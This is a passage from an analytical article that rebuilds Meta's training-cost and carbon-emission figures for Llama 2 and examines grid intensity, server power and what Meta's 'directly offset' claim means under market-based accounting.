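The on-demand rates from Amazon, Microsoft and Google aren't directly comparable with the AI Index's $2.29, which assumed a three-year commitment. The cheapest price is from Vast.ai, a marketplace where individual owners rent out their machines, but training a 70B model takes around 2,000 GPUs in one place on a fast network.

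Prices for chips of this generation have also stopped falling. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, groups the A100 with other GPUs released between 2020 and 2023 and finds that the group's median on-demand price rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The A100's own price may have moved differently, because the group includes the faster H100 and the set of listings changes from month to month. Still, the rise fits poorly with a cost model in which hardware loses 28% of its value every year.

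By 2024, Meta was spending far more than any of these figures on a single model. Llama 3.1 405B took 45 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. AI Index estimates that the 405B cost $170 million at cloud prices, 43 times its 2024 estimate for the 70B. Epoch AI estimates the 405B's amortised cost at $50 million, about 45 times the $1.1 million calculated here for the 70B. By either method, a dollar bought Meta about as much training compute in 2024 as it had a year earlier.

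## From GPU-hours to carbon emissions

Meta put the emissions from pretraining Llama 2 at 539 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (tCO2eq), a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The Llama 2 paper gives neither the formula nor the carbon intensity (kilograms of CO2 equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity) used to calculate this total, but both are easy to work out from the published figures.

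### Rebuilding Meta's figures

In the paper on the first Llama models, Touvron and colleagues did print their formula:

emissions = GPU-hours × power per GPU × PUE × carbon intensity

"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" uses a PUE of 1.1 to account for the data centre's overhead, and the US average carbon intensity of 0.385 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Applying the same two values to Llama 2's GPU-hours and power caps gives almost exactly the emissions Meta reported.

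| Model | Electricity (MWh) | Recalculated emissions (tCO2eq) | Meta's figure (tCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 81.1 | 31.224 | 31.22 |
| 13B | 162.2 | 62.448 | 62.44 |
| 34B | 399.8 | 153.907 | 153.90 |
| 70B | 756.9 | 291.422 | 291.42 |
| All four | 1,400.0 | 539.001 | 539.00 |

Only the last column contains Meta's own figures. The small differences disappear if Meta truncated its figures to two decimal places instead of rounding them. The 539 tonnes was therefore calculated from a formula, not from metered electricity use. The three models released for download in 2023 account for 385 tonnes of that total.

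The match also shows that Meta adjusted for PUE, as Touvron and colleagues write in the caption to their emissions table. They write in the main text that the total leaves out cooling, but without the factor of 1.1 it would be 490 tonnes. The adjustment appears in the emissions column, not the power column. A carbon intensity of 0.4235 with no PUE would give the same total, but it would be a strange coincidence for that value to equal the product of the two earlier ones. The main text is still right that the total omits networking and the non-GPU parts of the servers.

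### Rated power and actual power

The formula assumes that every GPU drew its maximum permitted power for every reported hour. Real training runs use less. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) found that even demanding workloads on H100 servers drew on average no more than 76% of rated power. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27–37%, while a model based on the number of operations per server had an average error of 11.5%. The paper cites Meta's Llama figures as an example of estimates based on rated power. If the 76% also held for Llama 2's A100s, this correction alone would lower the total to 410 tonnes.

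Counting the rest of the server has the opposite effect, and it is larger. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server has a maximum power of 6.5 kW, of which the GPUs account for only 3.2 kW. The processors, memory, fans and network cards make up the other half. The electricity bill in the amortised cost estimate already allowed for this by taking whole-server power at 75% of its rating, with a PUE of 1.1. For emissions, the same assumptions give:

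3,311,616 GPU-hours × 0.8125 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × 0.385 = 855 tonnes

This estimate is 59% higher than Meta's. Accounting for the lower power cap on the 34B model's GPUs would reduce it by about 16 tonnes. Counting the network switches between servers would add some back, but neither estimate includes them.

Meta could presumably have measured the power instead. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) did this for Google's AI machines, using power supply readings averaged over five-minute intervals and adding an estimated 4% for losses in converting the current. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), most research on training emissions relies on some form of reverse engineering because the exact power consumption is unavailable. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) covers 5,227 open models with more than 5,000 downloads each. Few of them come with all the information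 the calculation needs, so the paper estimates missing training times from the number of operations and the speed of the GPUs. Llama 2 is well documented by comparison, since Meta published the hours, the chip and the power caps.

### The local grid and the making of the chips

The first Llama paper used the US average so that Touvron and colleagues could compare models as if they had all been trained in the same data centre. This choice can affect the result more than anything else in the formula. For BLOOM, whose grid had a carbon intensity of only 0.057, they give 27 tonnes using the actual grid and 183 using the US average. For Meta's OPT-175B, whose grid was at 0.231, the figures are 82 and 137.

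Meta hasn't published which grid powered Llama 2's training, but its company-wide data allow a better guess than the national average. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Meta's 2023 data lists 55.2 million gigajoules of electricity, or 15.3 million MWh, and 5.14 million tonnes of emissions from the grids that supplied Meta's purchased energy. That works out at 0.335 kg per kilowatt-hour, 13% below the value in Meta's formula.

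| Power assumption | Electricity (MWh) | OPT's grid (0.231) | Meta's 2023 average (0.335) | US average (0.385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, at 76% of rating | 1,064 | 246 | 356 | 410 |
| GPUs only, at full rating (Meta's method) | 1,400 | 323 | 469 | 539 |
| Whole servers, at 75% of rating | 2,220 | 513 | 744 | 855 |

The last three columns are in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The bottom row has the most realistic power figure because it includes the rest of the server, which a GPU needs to run. With Meta's average grid, it gives about 740 tonnes. This is probably a better central estimate than 539, though a cleaner or dirtier local grid could easily change it by a third.

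These totals exclude emissions from making the hardware, which Touvron and colleagues mention but don't estimate. In Meta's 2023 emissions accounts, capital goods such as servers and data-centre buildings account for 4.84 million tonnes, almost as much as electricity. That ratio is surely too high for Llama 2, whose emissions it would nearly double. Company accounts count all the emissions from making a server in the year it is bought, and Meta was expanding quickly, whereas the 70B model would have occupied 2,048 GPUs for 35 days, about 2% of a five-year working life.

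### Comparisons with other models

Emissions from the final pretraining runs rose by 80% between generations, from 300 tonnes for the first Llama models (14, 23, 90 and 173 tonnes) to 539 tonnes for Llama 2. Meta used the same formula both times, so this comparison is much more reliable than either total on its own. The first Llama paper also gives a total of 1,015 tonnes, but that is an estimate for about five months of development, so comparing it with Llama 2's 539 would wrongly suggest a reduction of nearly half.

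If the ratio of development to final runs was the same for Llama 2 as for the first generation, Llama 2's development would have emitted about 1,800 tonnes by Meta's method. This inference is as weak as the one for GPU-hours, for the same reasons.

Meta reports emissions of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, 31 times its figure for Llama 2 70B. Training compute was 45 times as large, so emissions per operation fell by about a third. The H100's peak speed per watt is 1.8 times the A100's, which would have allowed a larger drop. Emissions per operation probably didn't fall that far because the larger run had lower utilisation.

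Comparisons between companies are less reliable. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* includes an outside estimate of 3,088 tonnes for GPT-4, based on 7,200 MWh of electricity. That implies a carbon intensity of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour, which differs from Llama 2's and so explains part of the gap in emissions.

### What "directly offset" means

Touvron and colleagues write that Meta's sustainability programme "directly offset" 100% of the emissions. In its accounts, Meta describes something other than paying for 539 tonnes of carbon savings or removals elsewhere, which is how most readers would understand the phrase.

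Companies report the emissions from their purchased energy in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where a company consumes electricity. The market-based method uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Under this method, a wind or solar farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and the buyer can count a megawatt-hour of its own consumption as zero-emission. The buyer still receives the same electricity as its neighbours.

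For 2023, the year of Llama 2's release, Ernst & Young list 5,141,350 tonnes by the location-based method and 1,658 by the market-based method. Meta also used credits for removing 53,050 tonnes of CO2 from the atmosphere. According to Meta's *2024 Sustainability Report* (2024), these covered its remaining purchased-energy emissions and the emissions from fuel it burned itself. The credits equal about 1% of the location-based figure, so certificates account for nearly all of the emissions Meta cancelled. If Llama 2 had a proportional share, certificates cancelled all but about 0.2 of its 539 tonnes. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025) lists similar figures for the following year, with 5,967,348 tonnes by location and 1,358 by market.

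These accounts don't link any particular certificates to Llama 2. The claim is based on a company-wide programme, and the Llama 2 paper supports it with a footnote that cites Meta's report on 2021, which can't document purchases for models released in July 2023. Meta later used clearer wording for Llama 3.1, labelling the 8,930 tonnes as location-based and giving a market-based figure of zero.

How much the certificates reduced actual emissions depends on where they came from. Meta bought some on the open market and some through energy suppliers. Others came with virtual power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts that guarantee a new project a price for its electricity without delivering the electricity to the buyer. Such a contract can help a developer finance a wind farm that would otherwise not exist, but buying a certificate from a farm that is already running may do very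 little to reduce emissions. The published review doesn't break the total down by source.

Timing is the other common objection. Meta calculates its 100% by dividing a year's renewable electricity by a year's consumption across all its operations, and it now words the goal as matching its "annual" use. Cruz (2026) argues in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, a critical post on a consultancy's blog, that such a total doesn't describe the power actually running the servers. This matters for a training run, which draws roughly the same power day and night for weeks. Solar certificates can cover its yearly total, but at night the GPUs run on the grid's other sources, which can include fossil fuels.

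The accounting rules may change. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate targets, will require large users to disclose how well their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which wrote the two methods, is also revising its standard for purchased energy. The new version is expected in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

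Some of Meta's investors object to the company's effects on local grids. PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page arguing for a shareholder vote, cites gas turbines planned for a Meta data centre in Louisiana and a coal plant in Nebraska whose closure has been delayed by Meta's demand. On the same page, the investors ask for an energy strategy that leads to "actual emission reductions".

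Meta responds that its purchases do add clean power. In its report on 2022, it describes adding new renewable projects to the grids that support its data centres as a core focus. By the end of 2023 it had contracts for more than 11,700 megawatts. Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) credits clean-energy buying with cutting emissions by 23.8 million tonnes since 2021. That figure seems to be the sum of the yearly gaps between the two accounting methods, which were about 6.6 million tonnes in 2023 and 7.4 million in 2024, so critics who doubt the market-based method will doubt the savings too. The new projects are better evidence, but less than half of the more than 30 gigawatts Meta has now contracted is generating, according to Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*.

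The gap between the methods has kept growing with Meta's data centres. In *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, Clancy (2026) puts Meta's total 2025 emissions, including its supply chain, at 11.9 million tonnes after accounting for its energy contracts and 21.7 million by the location-based method. Meta is reconsidering its 2030 target for net-zero emissions across its operations and supply chain, but it still reports matching all its electricity use with clean energy purchases.

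The offset claim for Llama 2 is defensible under market-based rules, but it doesn't mean the training ran on carbon-free electricity. The location-based estimates better reflect what the power stations emitted.

### Does open release save emissions?

Touvron and colleagues also argue that because Meta released the models openly, other companies won't need to repeat the pretraining, "saving more global resources". The first Llama paper stated this only as a hope.

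The argument works whenever someone adapts Llama 2 instead of pretraining a similar model. Fine-tuning on example answers can take a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining, as it did for Llama 2-Chat. By Meta's method, avoiding two repeats of the 70B model's pretraining would save 583 tonnes, more than the whole family emitted. Meta itself reused the models for Code Llama. Reuse is also common in general. *Hugging Carbon* puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, at more than two million, and the great majority are presumably adaptations of a much smaller number of pretrained models.

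But most downloads didn't replace a pretraining run. Few of the people who fine-tuned Llama 2 could have spent a million dollars or more on training their own 70B model, and those who could often pretrained their own models anyway. K2-65B's developers pretrained a model of similar size and ability from scratch, and Meta soon replaced Llama 2 with larger models of its own. Released weights are of limited use to a developer who wants to choose the training data, study the training process or beat the existing model.

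Running the models also produces emissions, and free release encourages people to run them. Using a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the operations per token that training does. Llama 2 70B would match the compute of its own pretraining after processing 6 trillion tokens, three times its training corpus, or 6 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each. It would probably match the energy used in pretraining sooner, since GPUs tend to have lower utilisation when they generate text one token at a time. The total number of tokens Llama 2 has processed is unknown.

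In the first Llama paper, Touvron and colleagues point out that a small model trained for longer can end up cheaper to run than a larger one of equal quality. If people used Llama 2 7B or 13B in place of a bigger model, the release could have saved energy in use as well as in training. Whether it did depends on what they would have run otherwise and how much of the use was new. Avoided pretraining runs probably did save some emissions, but Meta doesn't estimate how many runs were avoided, so the saving can't be subtracted from the 539 tonnes.
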